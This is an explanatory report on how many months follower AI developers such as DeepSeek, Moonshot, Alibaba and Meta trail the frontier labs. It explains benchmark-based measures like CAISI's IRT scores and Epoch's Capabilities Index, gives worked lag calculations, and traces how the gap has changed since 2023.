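# How Far Follower AI Developers Trail the Capability Frontier

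## What is the capability frontier, and who is behind it?

A few AI companies, currently almost all American, build the most capable AI models. These models define the capability frontier, and other companies reach the same level some months later. Estimates of the delay differ. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of V4, a pair of large language models (programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, reason and write software). Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), estimated that the strongest version trailed the best models in the world by "approximately 3 to 6 months". CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the same model itself that month and put the delay at about eight months.

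### The terms

The *capability frontier* is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. Measurements nearly always count only models that the public can use, so "the frontier" means the public one unless noted otherwise. Developers finish models some time before releasing them, and they never release some of them. A frontier that included unreleased models would be further ahead, by a distance outsiders can't measure well.

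To find out how capable a model is, researchers give it a *benchmark*: a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, the same for every model. One that CAISI built, CTF-Archive-Diamond, consists of 285 hard puzzles from a cybersecurity training site. In puzzles of this kind the solver typically has to find a weakness in a program and use it to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four models that CAISI compared, solved 71% of them, and DeepSeek V4 Pro an estimated 32%. On a set of competition mathematics problems the same two models scored 100% and 97%. (A test on which every strong model scores above 90% can't tell them apart very well, so the second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks.)

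A developer can therefore be close to the frontier in one subject and far from it in another. Any single figure for how many months it trails depends on how the subjects are averaged. CAISI gives equal weight to five: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Giving most of the weight to mathematics would produce a smaller gap from the same results, while giving most of it to cybersecurity would produce a larger one.

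A *follower developer*, or *follower*, is a developer whose best model is less capable than the best model available at the time. Its *lag* is the time between the frontier reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. CAISI's figure of eight months is a lag in this sense, because CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

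*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), that a developer uses to train a model. It measures what went into the model, where a benchmark measures what came out, and a follower can be further behind on one than on the other. Many developers don't publish the number, but for V4-Pro a rough estimate is easy. A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts as the model works through text. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion of them. It is a "mixture-of-experts" model, though, which means that only some of the parameters, about 49 billion, do any work on a given token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

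6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^25 FLOP.

That leaves out the later rounds of training, which teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems step by step, so the true figure is higher.

An *open-weight model* is a model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A *closed model* is available only through services its developer controls, such as a website, an app or a programming interface (API). *Open-weight models*, a page where the research group Epoch AI collects its measurements of the gap, likewise defines an open-weight release as one that makes the core parameters public.

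CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 by running it on cloud graphics processors, without needing DeepSeek's own service. Anyone else with the hardware can do the same, including people who want a model without safeguards. A developer can block a user of a closed model or withdraw the model, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied.

Running the largest open-weight models takes large machines. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the flagship of the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that the model's weights fill about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, which is too large for a single consumer graphics card. Companies, universities, governments and well-funded criminals can rent the machines they need.

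### Leaders and followers in December 2026

By most accounts, three US companies lead: Anthropic with its Claude models, OpenAI with GPT and Google with Gemini. In October 2026, their top models included Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released newer versions by the end of November.

Accounts differ on who is at the frontier. When Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), gave scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that rates models on a single index. Opus 5.5 scored 58, Kimi 55, and Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon 53 each. Taken literally, the definition of a follower would put OpenAI and Google among the followers that day, two points behind Moonshot.

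That reading is unreliable. 问舟 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but 13th overall on Agent Arena, a leaderboard that rates models by what happens in real users' sessions, such as whether the user confirms that a task is done, complains, or has to correct the model. Results vary even on the same benchmark. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives Kimi 65.7% and Opus 5.5 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of how well models carry out tasks at a computer's command line. Alibaba's own chart for the same test, published three weeks later, gives Kimi 67.2 and Opus 5.5 59.6. The two companies most likely ran the models with different settings, but the discrepancy makes a gap of a few points weak evidence of who is ahead.

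The division into leaders and followers is partly a convention. In this report, followers are developers whose best models have usually trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on broad measures, even if they score higher on particular tests.

| Developer | Country | Newest main models (2026) | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | China | V4-Pro (August), V4.1-Flash (September, updated October) | Open |
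| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Open since November |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.4 (November) | Closed so far; release planned |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max (November), Qwen4-35B-A3B (December) | Max closed, 35B open |
| Meta | US | Muse Wonder, Muse Spark Open (both October) | Wonder closed, Spark Open open |

DeepSeek's newest model belongs to its line of smaller, cheaper models. The company's release list shows the finished version of V4-Pro in August 2026, followed by two versions of V4.1-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's report on the first of these, reports a score of 74.2% on Deep-SWE v1.1, a software engineering test, against 74.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek made these measurements itself, and its rivals have since released newer models.

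Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, the model that startled financial markets in July. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, opened GLM-5.4 to subscribers of its coding service on November 23. *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), a notice from the Chinese business news service Yicai (第一财经), adds that the API will follow once Z.ai finishes a safety assessment, that the company plans to release the weights, and that a considerably larger model is on its way.

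Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, launched Qwen4-Max on November 16 without releasing its weights. It advertised coding scores near the top of the field, but Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, notes that Alibaba's charts were more mixed. Qwen4-Max scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5 on Deep-SWE (75.7 to 74.2) but much lower on Terminal-Bench (48.5 to 59.6). Less than three weeks later, Alibaba released the weights of a much smaller related model, as TechNode reported in *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

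Among Western followers, Meta has the longest list of models. It released Muse Spark 1.3 in September through two of its own services, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). In mid-October it released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and a few days later the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta makes its claim for the open model in the title of its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta concedes that Muse Spark Open is weaker than Muse Wonder, according to the news site AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026).

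The others are Amazon, Microsoft, the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models. Amazon and Microsoft train their own models, but each is also a major investor in a leader (Amazon in Anthropic, Microsoft in OpenAI) and sells that leader's models to its cloud customers. Being behind the frontier therefore hurts them less than it hurts Mistral, which has no such partner. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* describes Mistral's selling point as letting European firms use its open-weight models without handing their data to American companies.

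Axios also lists developers that compete mainly in a particular language or market: Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea, Preferred Networks in Japan, and the developer of the Falcon models in the United Arab Emirates. Japan's Sakana AI claims near-frontier results for Fugu Ultra, a system that uses the US companies' models as interchangeable parts. Such a developer has no lag in the ordinary sense, because its product improves whenever the leaders' models do, but it would lose its near-frontier capability if those companies cut off its access.

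### Open-weight, Chinese and follower: three overlapping groups

Commentators often treat "open-weight models", "Chinese models" and "models behind the frontier" as one group because, for a while, the three labels applied to nearly the same companies. The leading US companies chose early to keep their best models closed, while many of the strongest Chinese developers publish their weights. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist quoted in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), argues that openness lets Chinese developers draw on programmers worldwide to test and improve their models.

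The labels "open-weight", "Chinese" and "follower" no longer describe the same set of models. Qwen4-Max is Chinese and closed, Mistral's models are French and open-weight, and Muse Wonder is a closed model from an American follower. Alibaba and Meta each keep a strong model closed and release the weights of a weaker one. A model's status can also change. Kimi K3.1 Pro was closed for almost two weeks between its launch and the release of its weights, and GLM-5.4 is closed now.

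Published estimates of the gap depend partly on which groups the evaluator compares. Epoch AI compares open-weight with closed models, regardless of country. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. CAISI compares the best publicly released US and Chinese models, whether open-weight or closed, and estimates a gap of roughly eight months. The two estimates also differ because the organisations use different tests and calculations.

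If other Chinese developers followed Alibaba and stopped publishing the weights of their flagship models, Epoch's measure of the open-weight lag would grow even if Chinese models kept improving at the same pace, while CAISI's measure of the Chinese lag would not change. If a US leader published the weights of its best model, the open-weight lag would immediately fall to zero and the Chinese lag would stay the same. Neither comparison is designed to measure the lag of a Western follower with a closed model, such as Meta with Muse Wonder.

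### Why the lag matters for safety

Some developers' safety policies, and some laws, set lighter requirements for models below the frontier. DeepSeek adopted such a policy in December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company may publish the weights of a model that is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight one, but a model that matches or beats it needs further analysis, safeguards and approval. In the top tier, DeepSeek must first document that the model stays safely short of the company's red lines. It makes the comparison separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control, so a model can be in different tiers for different risks. The EU's AI Act has a similar effect because it adds duties for models above a threshold of training compute. The usual argument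 for such rules is that a weaker model adds little danger when stronger ones already exist, and that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. How much this helps depends on the length of the lag. If lags hold steady, a developer three months behind will match the public frontier of December 2026 by March 2027, and one eight months behind will match it by August 2027. Any weights they then publish cannot be recalled.

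## How is a lag measured in months?

Benchmark scores are percentages, so measuring a lag in months requires converting scores into time. CAISI and Epoch AI both do this in two stages. They first combine the results of many benchmarks into a single ability score for each model, then use release dates to convert differences in ability scores into months. The choices in the second stage can change the estimated lag by several months, even when the ability scores stay the same.

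### Item response theory

Raw percentages from different tests are hard to combine. A model that scores 60% on a hard test may be more capable than one that scores 90% on an easy test, and evaluators rarely run every model on every test. Examiners have the same problem when students take different exams. Their solution, *item response theory* (IRT), estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from one table of right and wrong answers.

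CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest version of the theory, in which each model has one ability, θ, and each task has one difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the model's ability equals the task's difficulty, x is 0 and the chance of success is 50%. The chance is about 95% if ability is 3 units higher than difficulty, and about 5% if it is 3 units lower.

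The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A little algebra gives p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ). Raising θ by a fixed amount therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. CAISI reports abilities on a stretched scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, and in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) a 400-point increase corresponds to ten times the odds of solving a task. (One unit of θ is then about 174 points, and 200 points roughly triple the odds.)

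On this scale, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1260. The difference is 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of

10^(460/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14.

On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93% (14/15). The same 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 a success rate of about 61% on a task that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time, and about 99% on one that DeepSeek solves 90% of the time. The gap in ability is identical in all three cases, but the gap in success rates ranges from 9 to 51 percentage points.

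The factor of 14 applies to a single task, and differences across whole benchmarks are smaller. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, the set of cybersecurity puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about five times DeepSeek's. A smaller difference is expected if the puzzles vary a lot in difficulty, because puzzles that are easy for both models or too hard for both do not separate them.

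The same formula lets an evaluator compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test, model B scores 80% on a hard one, and model C took both, scoring 80% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. Assume for simplicity that all questions within a test are equally difficult. C's odds on the easy test are 4 to 1 and A's are 1 to 1, so C is ahead of A by a factor of 4. By the same reasoning, B is ahead of C by a factor of 4. B is therefore ahead of A by a factor of 16 and should score about 94% on the easy test. DeepSeek's 32% on the cybersecurity puzzles is an estimate of this kind. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the puzzles and used its fitted model to estimate the overall result.

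The scores have error margins, which depend on how many tasks a model attempted. CAISI gives both V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 a 95% interval of ±28 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 460 ± 40 points, or between 11 and 18 times the odds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI had much less data when they tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Its cyber score has a wider interval than the others because it is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

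CAISI measures the lag by plotting each model's ability score against its release date. For each country, it fits a straight line through the frontier models, which are those that scored higher than every earlier model from that country. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the lines start with OpenAI's o1, when, according to CAISI, frontier models began to support reasoning (working through a problem step by step before answering). The vertical distance between the American and Chinese lines is the score gap, and the horizontal distance is the lag. CAISI also names the American model that a Chinese model most resembles. For example, it matched V4 Pro to GPT-5.

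### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's single score, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of individual tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models with overlapping sets of benchmarks connect the rest, as model C did above. By mid-2026 the index used 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

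The formula has one more ingredient than CAISI's:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)).

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's *slope*, which controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles), which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

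| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

An ECI point doesn't correspond to a fixed change in a model's odds of success, because the slope differs between benchmarks. Gaining ten points multiplies the odds by about 2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. A point on CAISI's scale does correspond to a fixed change, but only because CAISI assumes that every task has the same slope.

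The formula doesn't fix where the scale starts or how large a point is. For example, adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to them. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, since scores near the extremes carry little information. The fit uses no release dates or computing power figures, so any steady rise over time comes from the benchmark results.

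The main assumption is that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it can't and say they chose it for simplicity. They found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software problems, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Still, the number correlates well (R² = 0.85) with the *time horizon* from the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate.

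Existing scores can also change, because Epoch fits all models and benchmarks jointly and new results for one model can shift another's score. These shifts affect the measured lag.

### Epoch's matching procedure

Epoch AI measured the open-weight lag for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it

1. took the open-weight model with the highest ECI available on that day;
2. looked back along the frontier for the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that open-weight model;
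3. counted the days since that date.

The four-month lag that Epoch reported in May is the average of these daily counts.

Epoch tested whether one model was "not significantly better" than another using a *bootstrap*, a standard way of estimating uncertainty by resampling. It drew a new set of benchmark scores at random from the real ones, so that some scores appeared more than once and others not at all, and refitted the whole index. It repeated this many times and compared the two models in each version. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the versions, Epoch counted it as having plausibly caught up.

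This rule favors the follower, because a closed model that came out ahead in 94 of 100 versions would still count as matched. When Epoch applies a stricter rule, requiring the open-weight model's own score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises from four months to six.

Both rules are valid, but the 5% rule gives the most recent frontier that the follower might have reached, while the strict rule gives the most recent one it has reached on the best estimate. Under the 5% rule, noisier scores produce shorter lags. If the benchmarks were so noisy that no model was ever significantly better than another, every follower's lag would be zero. A short lag under this rule can therefore mean either that a follower is close or that the data are too imprecise to show how far behind it is.

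(Epoch has since changed how it fits the index, and now gets its uncertainty from a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each score directly. The four-month figure comes from the bootstrap version.)

### A worked example: Kimi K2.6

Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026. In the data behind Epoch's calculation it has an ECI of 151.60. These are the closed models that set the frontier around that score:

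| Model | Release date | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 7, 2025 | 150.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 154.19 |

Kimi K2.6 scores above GPT-5 Pro and below Gemini 3 Pro, and no closed model released between those two scored higher than 151.60. The frontier therefore passed Kimi's level on November 18, 2025. Under the strict rule, the lag is the 153 days from then until April 20, or 5.0 months, give or take a day.

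The lag calculated from the same table depends on which frontier model one counts from. Kimi K2.6 was released 6.4 months after GPT-5 Pro and 8.4 months after GPT-5, which is about as capable as Kimi K2.6. The frontier moves in steps, and a follower's capability usually falls between two of them. Counting from the higher step fits the definition of lag used here, because that is when the frontier first reached the follower's level.

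The 5% rule can only shorten the 5.0-month lag. If the bootstrap did not show Gemini 3 Pro to be significantly better than Kimi K2.6, the count would start when GPT-5.2 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro at the frontier, and the lag would be 4.3 months. If GPT-5.2 Pro was not significantly better either, the count would start with the next frontier models, on February 5, and the lag would be 2.4 months. The published error margins aren't enough to determine which lag is right. The intervals for Kimi K2.6 (148.4 to 159.3) and Gemini 3 Pro (150.8 to 161.4) mostly overlap, but the difference could still be significant because Epoch compares the two models within each resampled version, where they share many of the same errors.

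A matched lag also grows by one day per day until the follower releases something better. By May 28, the end of Epoch's window, Kimi K2.6 was still the best open-weight model in the index, and its strict lag had grown from 5.0 to 6.3 months. Epoch's daily average includes this waiting time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a page of charts on GitHub, measures the lag only on days when a new open-weight model takes the open-weight lead. It otherwise uses the strict rule, but applies it to the Artificial Analysis index. Each lag is shortest on the day of release, so this method tends to give shorter lags than a daily average would.

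### Dividing the score gap by the yearly trend

The other way to measure a lag in months uses the score gap. If the frontier rises by r points a year and a follower is G points below it, the follower is about G / r years behind. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other on their original scale, with the frontier rising 0.55 units a year, and concluded from this that the developers were probably a few months apart.

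The division needs a value for r. In an analysis of data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier non-reasoning models. Epoch AI had previously estimated a rate of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after it. Using 14 or 15 for r makes little difference here.

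On April 20, 2026, the best model in the index was GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.73. Kimi K2.6's score gap was

157.73 − 151.60 = 6.13 points,

and 6.13 / 14 = 0.44 years, or 5.3 months. That is reassuringly close to the 5.0 months from matching. (At the old pace of 6 points a year, the same gap would have been worth about a year.)

The agreement is partly luck. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35. The gap jumped to 7.75 points and the lag calculated by division rose to 6.6 months, while the matched lag grew by three days. Epoch's scores then changed as more results came in. By September Kimi K2.6 had fallen to 151.00, while GPT-5.4 Pro had risen to 158.55 and GPT-5.5 Pro to 161.71. The table shows the result of each calculation with both sets of scores. Its last row uses the trend line that Epoch published with the September data, which reached 151.00 around the end of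 August 2025.

| How to compute Kimi K2.6's lag | Scores from May 2026 | Scores from September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time since a closed model first reached its score | 5.0 months | 5.0 months |
| Score gap on April 20, divided by 14 points a year | 5.3 months | 6.5 months |
| Score gap on April 23, divided by 14 points a year | 6.6 months | 9.2 months |
| Time from the date when the trend line reached its score | – | 7.6 months |

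These are all defensible estimates of one model's lag in a single week, and they range from five to nine months. The division method's result changes with every new frontier release. The trend-line method is steadier, but it compares the follower with where the trend puts the frontier, and the actual frontier reached Kimi's level about eleven weeks later than the trend line did.

Matching isn't always the stable method, though. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on April 7, 2026, scored 149.94 in the May data, 0.06 points below GPT-5. The first closed model to reach its level was therefore GPT-5, and its lag was 8.0 months. In the September data GLM-5.1 has 150.85, slightly above GPT-5 Pro, so the first closed model at its level is Gemini 3 Pro and the lag is 4.6 months. The score changed by less than one point, but the lag fell by more than three months because the frontier barely moved between August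 and November 2025. A follower whose score falls in such a flat stretch has a poorly determined lag.

The score gap averaged 8 points over Epoch's whole window. Dividing by 14 points per year gives a lag of almost seven months. On the same index, strict matching gives six months and the 5% rule gives four.

### What the score gap means

A score gap and a lag can change independently. If the frontier and the follower both improve twice as fast and the follower stays three months behind, the lag is unchanged but the gap in points doubles. The gap measures how much worse the follower's model is today, and the lag measures how long ago the frontier reached the follower's level. In June, yaroslavvb matched the open-weight GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. That lag sounds small, but yaroslavvb also noted a gap that sounds larger, with GLM-5.2 at 51 on the Artificial Analysis index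 and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, at 60.

It is hard to interpret the size of an ECI point. In its FAQ, Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but says that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a model 8 points ahead can complete tasks about 3 times as long.

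*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no existing measure of capability has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4. Elo-style scales do have a real unit, the odds of winning, but it applies only to beating opponents on that test.

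If that is right, it hurts the division method much more than matching. Matching uses only the order of the models, so Gemini 3 Pro would still be the first closed model above Kimi K2.6 if the top of the scale were stretched or every score were squared. Division uses the distances between scores, so a different but equally reasonable scale would give a different number of months. This seems to me the best argument for reporting lags by matching, even though the results are jumpy. Matching still depends on the ranking, which a different mix of benchmarks can change.

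### Backward-looking and forward-looking lag

All the lags computed so far look backward, measuring how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. A *forward-looking lag* measures how long the follower will take to reach the frontier's current level. People who want to know how much time they have before a new capability becomes available in open-weight form need this second measure.

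The backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ a lot. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, the best open-weight model in Epoch's May data was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, with a score of 145.81. OpenAI's o3 had been the first closed model to pass that score, on April 16, so the backward-looking lag was 3.7 months. In the same data, the first open-weight model to match GPT-5 was Kimi K2.6, in April 2026, so the forward-looking lag was 8.4 months. An observer in August could easily have used the 3.7-month lag to predict a match by the end of November.

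The backward-looking lag is roughly the score gap divided by the leaders' past rate of improvement, while the forward-looking lag is the score gap divided by the follower's future rate. The two would be equal if the lag were constant and the frontier rose smoothly. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, scored 157.33 in the September data, 5.15 points below Claude Fable 5, the best model at the time. Moonshot would reach Claude Fable 5's score in 6.2 months if it improved by 10 points a year, 4.4 months at 14 points a year, and 3.1 months at 20. Its past rate is some guide to which of these is likely, but a shortage of chips or a new training method could change its rate.

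For the newest models, the data can give only a minimum for the forward-looking lag, and any estimate of the full lag is a forecast. GPT-5.4 Pro came out on March 5, 2026, and scored 158.55 in the September data. No open-weight model in the index had reached that score by September 1, so its forward-looking lag was at least 5.9 months, and that minimum would keep rising daily until a model matched it.

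An average lag will be too short if it counts only the frontier models that followers have already matched, because it leaves out the ones that are hardest to match. Medical researchers would make the same error if they estimated average survival time without the patients who are still alive, since the people who live longest are the most likely to be missing.

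## How has the gap changed since 2023?

The gap shrank from more than a year in 2023 to between one and four months in January 2025. It then widened to roughly seven months by December 2025 and shortened again in the first half of 2026. Most general estimates for 2026 are between four and eight months. The early fall is too large to be an artefact of the method. The later changes are no bigger than the differences between methods, and they can show a trend in either direction depending on the index and starting date.

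### Matching GPT-4

In 2023 the gap was wide. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested models from that period on school maths problems, short programs, trivia and multiple-choice questions. They scaled the scores on each test so that the best was 100, then averaged them. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7, and Meta's Llama-2-70B, the first open-weight model to come anywhere near the frontier, averaged 39.9.

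OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Meta matched it with Llama 3.1 405B about 16 months later, in July 2024. According to TIME, a 2024 Epoch AI report concluded that open models were about a year behind. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of a test of solving unusual machine-learning problems, also found that Llama 3.1 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4's performance.

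A year later, in October 2025, Epoch AI found a much smaller gap over an overlapping period. The best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by three months on average, or about 7 points on its capabilities index (ECI). *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives the period for that average as January 2023 to October 2025.

The two numbers are compatible because the frontier hardly moved for a year after GPT-4. In the October 2025 data, Llama 3.1 405B has an ECI of 128.05, just below GPT-4o's 128.42. Meta therefore reached GPT-4's level 16 months after GPT-4's release, but only about ten weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4o, its newest model at the time. The 16 months is a forward-looking lag, while Epoch's average is backward-looking.

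Chinese developers were further behind than open-weight developers as a whole. Epoch AI found, with data up to December 2025, that American companies had built every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Much of the difference from the three-month average for open-weight models comes from the early years, when Meta made some of the strongest ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post analyzing 17 benchmarks, measured the lag separately for all open-weight models and for Chinese ones alone. The results were nearly the same from Llama 3.1 onward, but the Chinese lag was notably longer before then.

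China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who says China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and has been two to three months behind since. Epoch's maximum gap of 14 months contradicts the first figure, and its 2025 data and CAISI's results contradict the second.

### DeepSeek R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, with open weights just over four months later, on January 20, 2025. A newsletter on Epoch AI's site described R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Technology shares fell sharply, and CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000% over the following months.

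R1 was close to the frontier. It scored 139.3 on Epoch's index, between o1-mini (September 2024) and the full o1 (December 2024). Its lag is 4.3 months if measured from o1-mini, the last frontier model it beat, but only about one month if measured from o1, the first closed model to score higher. The 4.3-month lag is probably the source of Epoch's four-month minimum for Chinese models.

How sudden the change was depends on the index. DeepSeek released V3, the base model for R1, less than four weeks before R1. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb matched V3 to Claude 3 Opus and got a lag of 9.8 months, the longest in that series. On the ECI, the first closed model to score above V3 was o1-preview, so the lag was about three and a half months.

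Cloutier and colleagues are less impressed with R1. On their tests for the reasoning period, R1 was still 12.1 points behind o1-preview, and DeepSeek needed an updated version in May 2025 to catch up, 8.5 months after OpenAI's release. They also say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. (That is surely an exaggeration, but R1 was weak at the work that companies now pay most for. CAISI measured it at 25% on the software test SWE-Bench Verified, against 63% for GPT-5.)

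### The rest of 2025

The gap widened again over the next ten months. The table applies the strict matching rule to the strongest open-weight releases from R1 onward. It omits the May 2025 update of R1 because its score is too close to o1's to tell which model was ahead. Epoch revises its scores, so the figures come from three editions of the index: late 2025 for R1, September 2026 for Kimi K3, and May 2026 for the rest.

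| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | First closed model at that level | Lag at release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 139.3 | o1 (December 2024) | 1.1 months |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 25, 2025 | 145.8 | o3 (April 2025) | 3.3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 1, 2025 | 146.5 | o3 (April 2025) | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 27, 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (August 2025) or earlier | at least 5.7 months |
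| Kimi K2.6 | April 20, 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 5.0 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) or earlier | at least 4.4 months |

The lag was long in December 2025 because open-weight models gained less than one point between July and December, while the frontier moved from o3 and its contemporaries to GPT-5 and then Gemini 3 Pro. The gap in points also grew, from 4.2 on the day OpenAI released GPT-5 to 7.0 on the day DeepSeek released V3.2. An earlier edition of the index scored V3.2 slightly below Qwen3, but that would not change the lag on December 1, because o3 was also the first closed model to reach Qwen3's level.

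CAISI's tests from the same months are consistent with this. In September 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, the May update to R1, and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of them, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI did not estimate the gap in months. Its announcement quotes the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to give the scores more weight than the framing.

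In November, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release, CAISI found, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. These are some of the percentages of tasks solved:

| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
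| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 58.3 |
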